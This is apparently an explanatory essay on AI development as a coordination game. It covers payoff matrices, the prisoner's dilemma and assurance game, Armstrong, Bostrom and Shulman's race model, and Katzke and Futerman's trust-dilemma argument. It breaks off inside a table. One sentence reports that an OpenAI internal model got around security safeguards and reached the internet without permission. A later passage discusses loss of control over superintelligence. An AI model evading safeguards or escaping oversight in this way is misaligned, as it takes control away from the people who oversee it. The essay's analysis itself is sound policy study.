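# Coordination problems in AI development: prisoner's dilemmas, assurance games, public goods and focal points

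## Players, payoffs and the games they form

A coordination problem is a situation in which several parties would all prefer some joint outcome but their separate decisions fail to produce it. In AI development, that outcome is a slower pace, with more time for testing and safety research. Companies and governments may each want this and still race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, offers several explanations. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing whatever the others do. In an assurance game, each would gladly slow down if it could count on the others to do the same. Safety may also be a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute to it, so each party has a reason to leave the contributing to others. Parties who all want a limit must still settle on the same one, which is easier if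 one option seems obvious to everyone (a focal point).

The explanations matter because they call for different remedies. In an assurance game, an inspector who can certify in advance that each side will slow down mostly solves the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same certificate changes nothing by itself, because each side gets its highest payoff by racing while its rival slows down.

### Who plays, and what they choose between

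The most visible players are the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reported that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and the chairman of Google DeepMind all backed the view that frontier AI may be advancing too fast for safety measures to keep up. That month, Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* described the obstacle to slowing down at two levels: the companies, which compete directly, fear losing ground to one another, and President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

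States are therefore players too, and much of the formal literature is about the United States and China. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all work that matters to an economy or an army. They assume that each country guides the choices of its own companies. This assumption is convenient, but it fits poorly with the events of September 2026, when the heads of American companies were asking for restraint that their president refused.

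In the simplest games, each player can either race or hold back. Racing means developing at full speed at the cost of safety, and holding back means slowing down to a safer pace. A company that works faster because it has better engineers, and skips no tests, is not racing in this sense.

AI companies can hold back to different degrees, which a game with only two actions does not capture. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. (Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data.) Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. UA.News' *A six-week pause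 and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) added that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, while smaller-scale research continued. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. It said the pause had hurt its competitive position.

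### Reading a payoff matrix

A payoff matrix is a table with a row for each action of one player and a column for each action of the other. Each cell is a possible outcome and lists two payoffs, the row player's first. A payoff measures how much a player values the outcome overall, including profit, security, the chance of catastrophe and any concern for strangers.

Good motives therefore do not remove a dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that people who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, can all achieve less than if they had not pursued them rationally. A company that sincerely believes it is the most careful developer in the field may, for the public's sake, prefer "we race, they hold back" to every other outcome.

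When the two players are in the same position, four numbers with standard names fill the table. *T*, for temptation, is what a player gets by racing while the other holds back. *R*, for reward, is what each gets when both hold back. *P*, for punishment, is what each gets when both race. *S*, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets by holding back while the other races.

The numbers below are invented for illustration and measure nothing in the world. Set *T* = 66, *R* = 60, *P* = 50 and *S* = 34:

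| | Column holds back | Column races |
|---|---|---|
| **Row holds back** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Row races** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

If both players hold back (top left), each gets 60, but either could get 66 by racing alone, so this outcome is not stable. If only Row holds back (top right), Row gets 34 and could get 50 by racing too. The same is true of Column in the bottom left. If both race (bottom right), each gets 50, and neither has reason to switch, because a player who holds back alone gets 34.

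A Nash equilibrium, defined in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash 1951), is an outcome from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for the players. If both players here moved from racing to holding back, each player's payoff would rise from 50 to 60. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A move from the bottom right to the bottom left would not qualify, because Row would gain 16 and Column would lose 16.

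A quicker way to find the equilibrium of this table is to look for a dominant strategy. If Column holds back, Row gets 66 by racing and 60 by holding back. If Column races, Row gets 50 by racing and 34 by holding back. Racing is better in either case, which makes it a dominant strategy, and Nash pointed out that no equilibrium can include a dominated strategy. Any game with the order *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* has this structure and is a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each player needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that racing is best, so it makes no difference how well the players know or trust each other.

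The two players would each get 60 if both held back, but Nash's theory assumes that players act independently, without collaborating or communicating. That assumption is more realistic for AI companies than it sounds. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether coordinating an industry-wide slowdown would be legal under antitrust law, according to a Wired report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*. States can talk freely, but no court enforces their promises to each other. Without enforcement, a promise doesn't change the payoffs, and a player who has promised to hold back still gets 66 instead of 60 by breaking the promise if the other keeps it.

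Now suppose that racing turns out to be more dangerous than the players thought, so that every outcome in which anyone races is worth 20 less to both. Mutual restraint is still worth 60. The payoffs, again invented, become *R* = 60, *T* = 46, *P* = 30 and *S* = 14. (A single model, set out in a later section, can generate both sets of numbers.)

| | Column holds back | Column races |
|---|---|---|
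| **Row holds back** | 60, 60 | 14, 46 |
| **Row races** | 46, 14 | 30, 30 |

When both players hold back (top left), switching to racing now lowers a player's payoff from 60 to 46, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. When both race (bottom right), switching to holding back lowers it from 30 to 14, so mutual racing is also an equilibrium. The other two cells are not equilibria, because the lone racer would get 60 by holding back and the lone holdout would get 30 by racing. The best choice depends on what the other player does, so neither action is dominant. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, and its payoff order is *R* > *T* ≥ *P* > *S*.

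Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may also choose at random with fixed probabilities, which he called a mixed strategy. The assurance game has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. If each player holds back with probability 8/15, about 53 per cent, then racing and holding back give the other the same expected payoff of roughly 38.5. This equilibrium is unstable because a slightly higher chance that one player holds back makes holding back better for the other, while a slightly lower chance makes racing better. Risk dominance, covered in the fuller treatment of the assurance game, identifies the safer action for a player who has no idea what the other will do.

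In the prisoner's dilemma (the first table), each player gets 10 less from mutual racing than from mutual restraint. In the assurance game (the second table), the gap is 30. The greater danger in the assurance game makes mutual racing worse, but it also makes mutual restraint stable.

### Chicken, deadlock and harmony

Other orders of the same four numbers give other games, and three of them come up in arguments about AI.

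If *P* in the first table falls from 50 to 20, the order becomes *T* > *R* > *S* > *P*. This is chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Racing is still the best reply to a rival who holds back, but if both players race, both get the worst result in the table. In each of the two equilibria without randomising, one player races and the other holds back, and each wants to be the one who races. Abraham and colleagues regard chicken as generally unrealistic for AGI, but this depends partly on their model's assumption that the catastrophic cost is the same whether one country races or both do. They list this assumption among those that future work might change. If a second racer added enough danger, *P* could fall below *S*, which would make the game chicken.

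Deadlock has the order *T* > *P* > *R* > *S*. Racing is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so an agreement to hold back would leave both worse off. Rivals who believed the technology safe and wanted it soon would be in this position. Whether a race counts as a deadlock can depend on the period the payoffs cover. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round has *T* = 2.4, *P* = 2, *R* = 1 and *S* = 0.6, which is a deadlock. Over the whole race, however, unsafe development builds up a risk of losing everything, which a player looking only one round ahead would miss. Two players who always choose the safe action expect 59 each in total. Two who always choose the unsafe action each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss, which is less than 59 once the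 risk passes about 13 per cent.

In a harmony game, each player does best by holding back whatever the other does (*R* > *T* and *S* > *P*), so the only equilibrium is mutual restraint. Few people think that AI companies are playing this game. In Abraham and colleagues' model, it arises only if caution makes a country more likely to reach AGI first. They also mention that haste might lose its advantage if minor accidents provoked a public backlash that stalled development.

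### What a matrix leaves out

In the matrix, both players choose once and at the same moment, whereas real developers choose repeatedly and can watch each other do it. Even the order of moves can matter. If Row visibly holds back first in the assurance game, Column holds back too, because it gets 60 that way and only 46 by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, Column would respond to the same move by racing, which gives it 66.

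A two-player model is also too simple. Four companies with two actions each can produce sixteen outcomes, including some where a few companies hold back while others race. Games at different levels affect each other too, since a company that might slow down alongside its domestic rivals may still worry about a foreign one.

The tables also assume that every player knows everyone's payoffs, but a company knows its own safety spending and test results far better than a competitor's. This matters little in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player's own payoffs are enough to determine its best choice, but it can prevent cooperation in an assurance game, where the best choice depends on what the other side will do.

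Researchers also disagree about the payoffs, which is probably the most serious gap because the payoffs determine which game is being analysed. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, first models the contest between the United States and China as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth but both sides choose sabotage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, find that the same two countries face a trust dilemma as they race towards artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Abraham and colleagues allow either game, depending on how the shared risk compares with the advantage of coming first. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI systems, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as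 a stag hunt.

The players may also value the outcomes differently, and one player with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma is enough to produce its result for both. Suppose Row has the payoffs in the first table and Column, who takes the danger more seriously, has those in the second. Row races because racing is its dominant strategy. Column would rather both held back, but if it knows Row's payoffs, it can predict that Row will race. Column then does better by racing too, which gives it 30 instead of 14. Row ends with 50 and Column with 30, whereas mutual restraint would have given each of them 60.

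## The prisoner's dilemma: racing because it always pays

The prisoner's dilemma began as a test of Nash's equilibrium. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, had two colleagues play the same game a hundred times for pennies. According to Roth (1993), *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, if both players had chosen the equilibrium action every time, one would have earned nothing and the other 50 cents. If they had cooperated throughout, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar. They earned 40 cents and 65 cents, which Flood and Dresher took as evidence against the equilibrium theory. Nash replied that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game, in which each can react to what the other has done, so the result could not show how people should play a single round, which is the case this section covers.

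The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen (2005) dates his handout, "A Two-Person Dilemma", to May 1950. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they serve token sentences on a lesser charge. Whatever the other does, each suspect does better by confessing, yet both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Luce and Raiffa.

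### The case for calling AI development a prisoner's dilemma

Anyone who claims that AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma has to argue for it, because nobody set their payoffs as the prosecutor does in Tucker's story. The argument needs four premises: that coming first is worth a great deal, that a developer that holds back alone gives that up, that the harm from racing falls on everyone, so the racer bears only part of it, and that nobody can enforce an agreement to hold back.

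The largest prize for coming first is a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to dominate the world. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify belief in this prize as a central motive for racing, but they doubt that the winner would get it. A developer can come first by a small margin, which may not be enough for dominance. Large leads are also hard to keep, because rivals can train their own systems on the leader's outputs (distillation), steal the model or sabotage the data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' cybersecurity at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

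They concede that AI systems able to improve their own algorithms might open up a large lead quickly. The premise can also hold without world domination. A prisoner's dilemma requires only that the advantage of coming first rather than second outweigh the racer's own share of the danger. If developers think the danger is small, an ordinary commercial advantage would be enough. The premise would fail if a follower could benefit so much from the leader's work that it did better to let someone else go first, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues list among the limits of their model.

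Opponents of a moratorium often argue that a state that holds back will lose the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, which argued in October 2025 that the United States would give China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone. In the paper's own model, a state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for speed. If two equally capable states both race or both pause, each wins half the time. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent when small differences in capability are nearly decisive, and to about 68 per cent when the outcome is more uncertain.

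A developer far ahead of its rivals loses less by pausing alone. With the same settings that gave 82 per cent, a state with a 99 per cent chance of winning would still have a 96 per cent chance if it paused and its rival did not. The premise is therefore strongest in a close race. It also assumes that safety work slows a developer down, a slowdown that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls an "alignment tax".

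The premise about shared harm explains both why the players race and why racing is bad for them. In the previous section's first table, a player who races alone gains 6 while its rival loses 26. Katzke and Futerman object that a state racing towards superintelligence also endangers itself. It may provoke an adversary into attacking, it is more likely to lose control of what it builds, and even if it keeps control, the resulting concentration of power could end liberal democracy at home. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019), likewise considered the risk in an AI race more individual than in climate change, where the whole group suffers if the group fails.

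However, a racer exposed to the danger will stop only if the danger its own racing adds outweighs what it gains, and if its rival is racing anyway, much of the danger already exists. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares this to the Cold War, when both superpowers feared nuclear war but still built up their arsenals because each feared falling behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

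It also matters which payoff the danger lowers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first model the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 4, two cautious players get 3 each, two racers get 2 each, and a lone cautious player gets 0. After setting out the dangers of a race, they cut the payoff for two racers from 2 to 1. Racing is still dominant, because a player gets 4 rather than 3 by racing against a cautious player, and 1 rather than 0 by racing against another racer. To remove the dilemma, they would have to show that racing against a cautious player is worse than mutual caution, or that a player facing a racer does better by holding back.

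Han and colleagues point to treaties on climate, fisheries and timber, which have proved very hard to monitor and enforce among sovereign states. A government could, however, compel all the companies within its own country at once. The usual counterexamples between states are nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention. Abraham and colleagues cite both, but as evidence that adversaries restrain themselves once they recognise a grave shared risk, and in their model a large enough risk ends the dilemma. The treaties are weaker evidence that states can keep an agreement that each would still gain by breaking.

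### The first formal model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report that became a journal article in 2016, is the starting point for the formal literature. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from the range between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Capability mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but when *μ* is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

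The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions do not affect these odds. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a race with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. If both took full precautions, each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5. But a team that expects full precautions from its rival does best by cutting its own from 1 to about 0.82, because the extra wins outweigh the added risk. The best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70, the best reply to 0.70 is about 0.62, and the cuts continue until both teams reach 0.5. Because both have cut equally, each still wins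 half the time, but half of the wins now end in disaster, so each team expects only 0.25.

As in a prisoner's dilemma, the teams end up at an equilibrium that is worse for both than full safety. But this is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma, because each team's best safety level depends on its rival's.

The general result follows from one comparison. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *se*. It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added a risk of *ε* for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so the equilibrium safety level is

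*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Greater enmity lowers safety because it makes losing worse. More teams lower it because each is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues then solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

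| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in every row of the table. A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions when it finds that it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its safety level Δ below the leader's. Its expected payoff would then be *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The runner-up is therefore tempted to overtake whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*,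 so the leader lowers its safety to Δ/*e*. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.2, that means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

With two teams and no information, the same leader would have taken full precautions. A team that cannot see the gap between itself and its rival has to consider every possible gap, and a small cut in safety would change the winner in few of those cases. A team that sees a rival close behind knows that a small cut could change who wins.

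The results have exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams never reduces the danger when capabilities are all unknown or all public, but it can when each team knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5, for example, five teams are safer than two once *μ* passes about 3.8, because only weak teams then cut corners and a weak team seldom comes first out of five.

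### What later models changed

Han and colleagues objected that teams in the original model do not adapt to one another over time, and that nobody rewards caution or punishes recklessness. They proposed models in which teams repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development and learn from what succeeds. Abraham and colleagues thought the original model neglected why players invest in speed at all, and their own model includes explicit payoffs for coming first, coming second and the shared harm.

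Roussel and colleagues replaced the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing, which they considered closer to how governments decide. They also let the harm from a catastrophe exceed the benefit of winning, where Armstrong and colleagues had put every payoff between 0 and 1. This second change is smaller than it looks, because expected payoffs can be rescaled without affecting anyone's choices. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and catastrophe −3, the players behave as they would in the older model with enmity at 0.25. The change does add an interpretation, which is that two bitter rivals may act like friendly ones if both are frightened enough of the technology.

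The finding about information does not hold in a later model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes in its survey of the field. In that model, two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once. Firms that can adjust their speed need to see a rival's progress to respond to it. Advice to keep capabilities secret would therefore be risky if it rested on Armstrong's model alone.

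### Why promises and better communication do not help

Suppose two developers with the payoffs in the first table talk before they choose, and each promises to hold back. A developer that intends to race also wants its rival to hold back, because it then gets 66 instead of 50. It will make the same promise as an honest developer, so the rival learns nothing from the promise.

Knowing for certain what the other side will do would not stop either side from racing, because racing is a dominant strategy: it is the better choice whatever the other side does. Talking can help if it changes the payoffs, for example by convincing both sides that racing is more dangerous than they had thought.

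### The dilemma in the 2026 debate

Arguments of this kind were common in 2026, when people in the industry began to call for a slower pace. In *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, a September opinion piece in the Straits Times, Kim described AI as an arms race in which no one wants to slow down first. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive called for "pacing the frontier", and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) modelled his proposal as a game between two firms that can choose any speed from a standstill to a sprint. If the risk of disaster is low, sprinting is an equilibrium. Two firms that are level on safety then cannot sustain a joint slowdown permanently, at least if each responds only to the current state of the race and not to its rival's past behaviour.

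Kim's observation is weaker evidence for a prisoner's dilemma than it appears. A developer may refuse to go first because it would race whatever the others did, or because it doubts that they would follow. Advocates of racing often fail to separate these two reasons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that their case usually assumes that another country, typically China, is racing or soon will be. In a prisoner's dilemma that assumption would be unnecessary, because racing would be the better choice even if China had stopped. Advocates who give China's racing as their reason might slow down if China did.

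## The assurance game: racing out of distrust

A developer that races only because its rival might is like a hunter in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A group sets out to catch a deer, which it can do only if every hunter stays at his post. A hare runs past one of them, and he goes after it without scruple. Skyrms (2001) points out in *The Stag Hunt* that Rousseau never says how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, and the hunter's reasons for chasing the hare depend on that.

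In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) spelled out the hunter's preferences and applied them to states. Each hunter prefers venison to rabbit, so his first choice is for everyone to hunt the stag. His second is to chase a rabbit while the others stay, his third is for all to chase rabbits, and his last is to stay while another leaves. For states, these outcomes become mutual disarmament, being armed alone, an arms race, and being disarmed alone. This is the assurance game's order, *R* > *T* > *P* > *S*, so a hunter who was sure the others would stay would stay too.

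Jervis lists reasons why a hunter might not be sure that the others will cooperate. A companion may misunderstand the situation, be unable to resist a rabbit, or suspect a third member of the group. AI developers have similar doubts when they suspect that a rival underestimates the danger, has impatient investors, or is worried about some other company.

### How much trust restraint requires

Let *p* be the probability that a player assigns to the other holding back. Its expected payoff is then *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* if it holds back and *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P* if it races. Holding back is at least as good when

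*p*(*R* − *T*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*P* − *S*).

On the left is what the player gains by matching a cautious rival, multiplied by the chance that the rival is cautious. On the right is what it loses by trusting a racer, multiplied by the chance of that. Solving for *p* gives the lowest level of confidence at which holding back makes sense:

*p*\* = (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)).

In the running assurance matrix, where *R* = 60, *T* = 46, *P* = 30 and *S* = 14, *p*\* is 16/30, or about 0.53. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to race or hold back expects a payoff of 37 from holding back and 38 from racing, so it races. Game theorists call mutual racing the risk-dominant equilibrium because racing has the higher expected payoff at even odds. Mutual restraint is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because both players prefer it.

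John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined both terms, proposed in 1988 that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995. The choice matters more when the threshold *p*\* is high. Skyrms gives the hare a value of 3, a share of the stag 4, and a failed stag hunt 0, which puts *p*\* at 0.75. He concludes that rational players can still hunt the stag, but they need "a measure of trust".

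Participants need more trust in one another in larger groups. David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand people cannot. Suppose that four AI companies have the payoffs in the running matrix and that restraint succeeds only if all four hold back. Each company must then be at least 53 per cent sure that the other three will all hold back. If it judges them independently, it must be about 81 per cent sure of each one.

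A group that is already racing also has trouble stopping. Skyrms describes populations in which people adjust their behaviour to what has worked. Where nearly everyone hunts hare, a lone stag hunter catches nothing, so people keep hunting hare. Occasional random changes can switch the population from either kind of hunting to the other, but if they are rare, it spends almost all of its time hunting hare.

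He found two exceptions. In the first, one central figure deals with everybody and seldom changes strategy. If that figure switches to hunting stag, the rest will probably follow within two rounds. The population then spends about half its time hunting stag. In the second, people can learn whom to hunt with, and stag hunters prosper because they find one another and others imitate them. The first exception would apply to AI only if one developer's restraint directly made holding back more worthwhile for every other developer. The second offers AI developers little, because they can choose their partners but not their competitors.

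### How distrust feeds on itself

A player's confidence in its rival depends on what it thinks the rival expects. If Row and Column both have the payoffs in the running matrix, Column will hold back only if it is at least 53 per cent sure that Row will too. Row may therefore want restraint, know that Column wants it too, and still race because it doubts that Column trusts Row. Jervis adds that voicing such a suspicion makes the problem worse, since it gives the others more reason to expect the speaker to defect.

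A few determined racers can be enough to start this process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers' thresholds range evenly from 52 to 102 per cent and that no developer knows its rival's threshold. The 4 per cent of developers with thresholds above 100 race whatever they expect. Nobody can then be more than 96 per cent sure that a rival will hold back, so developers with thresholds above 96 race as well, which brings the share of racers to 12 per cent. Now nobody can be more than 88 per cent sure, so the share rises to 28 per cent, and the same reasoning then raises it to 60. That leaves nobody more than 40 per cent sure, which is below every threshold, so everyone races.

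Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model a similar process between two states that do not know each other's preferences. Each almost certainly prefers that neither acquire new weapons, but there is a small chance that it would arm whatever the other did. They find that even an arbitrarily small chance can make an arms race certain, but that talks can help if the chance is small enough.

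The result depends on how the other players' thresholds are distributed. If 4 per cent of developers always raced and all the rest had the 53 per cent threshold from the running matrix, each of the rest could be 96 per cent sure that another developer would hold back, and so would hold back too. The cascade happens only if enough developers would race unless they were nearly certain that others would hold back, and nobody has measured how many AI companies or governments would do so.

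States can deepen the distrust by protecting themselves. Many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe, a problem Jervis called the security dilemma. Between the wars, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. Its prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, but Jervis observes that the problem was what the fleet could do, whatever the British wanted.

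He thought that what a player loses by being exploited, *S*, drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today is likely to take the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A well-fed hunter can wait and see what the others do. Americans debating a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how much they stood to lose if the Soviets got ahead. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought letting the Soviets get the bomb first meant near-certain catastrophe.

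Planners can also overlook the cooperative outcome. A British army memorandum from 1903 discussed whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and it favoured building. Jervis notes that it did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

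In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman made the fullest case for treating the race to superintelligence as an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma". They take two assumptions from advocates of a US race and argue that these assumptions count against racing.

The first is that superintelligence would give the state that built it a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, the technology would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual improvement. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since otherwise a weaker state could still threaten retaliation.

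The second assumption is that states understand what superintelligence would mean and put their own survival first, a view international relations scholars call defensive realism. On this view, a state races to avoid being at an adversary's mercy, not because it wants to rule.

If both assumptions hold, a race threatens the racer's own survival in three ways, the first of which is war. An adversary would see a project that could cancel its nuclear deterrent as a threat to its existence, and it might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons the adversary might not attack. It might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and there would be no reason to race against it. It might not know about the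 project, but the construction sites and energy use would probably give it away. Or it might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Security good enough to stop spies from stealing the work would protect the leader's lead, but it would also give the adversary more reason to attack.

The second threat is loss of control. A system able to defeat every army would be just as dangerous to its makers if it escaped. The leap in ability that makes the advantage decisive would also leave little time to develop ways to control the system, and competition would take resources away from that work.

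The third is concentration of power at home. The few people who controlled such a system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier. Americans who race to protect liberal democracy from China could therefore lose it to whoever ran the American project. A race would also require speed and secrecy, so the public would have little say in how the system was built.

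Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer not to develop superintelligence if it believed that the other would not. They illustrate this with the following payoffs. (They print the column player's payoff first, and the table here puts the row player's first.)

| | Column holds back | Column races |
|---|---|---|
| **Row holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Row races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

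With these numbers *p*\* is 1/9, so a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that the other will. Restraint is therefore both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and verification of an agreement could be far from perfect and still be enough. But the numbers are illustrative and not based on estimates of the dangers.

### Whether danger makes restraint the better choice

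A race is an assurance game only if *R* exceeds *T*, meaning that a state would rather join a rival in holding back than race alone. A race can be terrible for both sides without meeting this condition. The three dangers support the condition to different degrees.

The threat of war is a good reason to treat the race as an assurance game, because a rival with no project of its own cannot win and so has a strong reason to attack a lone racer. Loss of control is a weaker reason, because part of that danger comes from competition, and a lone racer can take more time. Concentration of power lowers *T* only for leaders who object to it. An American president might object, but leaders who expected to control the system themselves might see it as a benefit. The argument about liberal democracy also does not apply to China's government, and an assurance game requires both players to prefer mutual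 restraint to racing alone.

Katzke and Futerman also claim that the trust required falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This is not true in general, because that gap, *R* − *P*, does not appear in the formula for *p*\*. If *P* and *S* in the running matrix each fall by 10, the gap grows from 30 to 40 but the threshold stays at 0.53. The threshold falls only if racing alone becomes less attractive or a mutual race becomes nearly as bad as losing, and their table assumes both.

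Another of their examples leads to a much higher threshold. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control. If it abstains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will develop the technology, which it considers as bad as losing control itself. A state that cares only about survival will go ahead, because a 10 per cent chance of disaster is better than a 20 per cent chance. It would abstain only if it were at least 90 per cent sure of China's restraint, compared with 11 per cent in the earlier example, so inspections would have to be very good.

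The most serious objection is to the assumption that states want only to survive. If survival scores 1 and disaster 0 in the same example, a state certain of China's restraint would get 1 by abstaining and 0.9 by going ahead, so it would abstain. But if the state also values dominance for its own sake, at more than a ninth of the value it places on survival, going ahead is worth more than 1, and it will go ahead even when it is certain that its rival will hold back. *T* then exceeds *R*, and if both states think this way, they no longer face a trust dilemma.

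Some advocates of racing do seem to want more than safety. Dario Amodei, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman's argument has less force against someone with that goal, and works best against people who say the United States must race only because China will.

Roussel and colleagues support a more limited version of the conclusion. Their model treats losing control as a disaster for everyone, and a "Trust" outcome arises only when that disaster is bad enough compared with the advantage of winning. When it is less severe, the only stable outcome for two nearly level states is that both race.

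### When companies can trust one another

Companies face less extreme stakes than states at risk of conquest, and they share courts, regulators and customers. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked what would make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. They defined cooperation as each company keeping its investment in safety, security and social impact at an acceptable level. Companies could still compete on research while doing this.

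They start from the inequality that gives *p*\* and identify five conditions that favour cooperation. One is high trust, which raises *p*, the company's confidence that the other will cooperate. The other four change the payoffs and so lower the confidence that it needs. Jervis had named the same levers for states. A change of 10 points in the running matrix, where *p*\* starts at 0.53, has these effects:

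| Condition | Change in the matrix | New *p*\* |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared upside**: mutual restraint is worth more | *R* rises to 70 | 0.40 |
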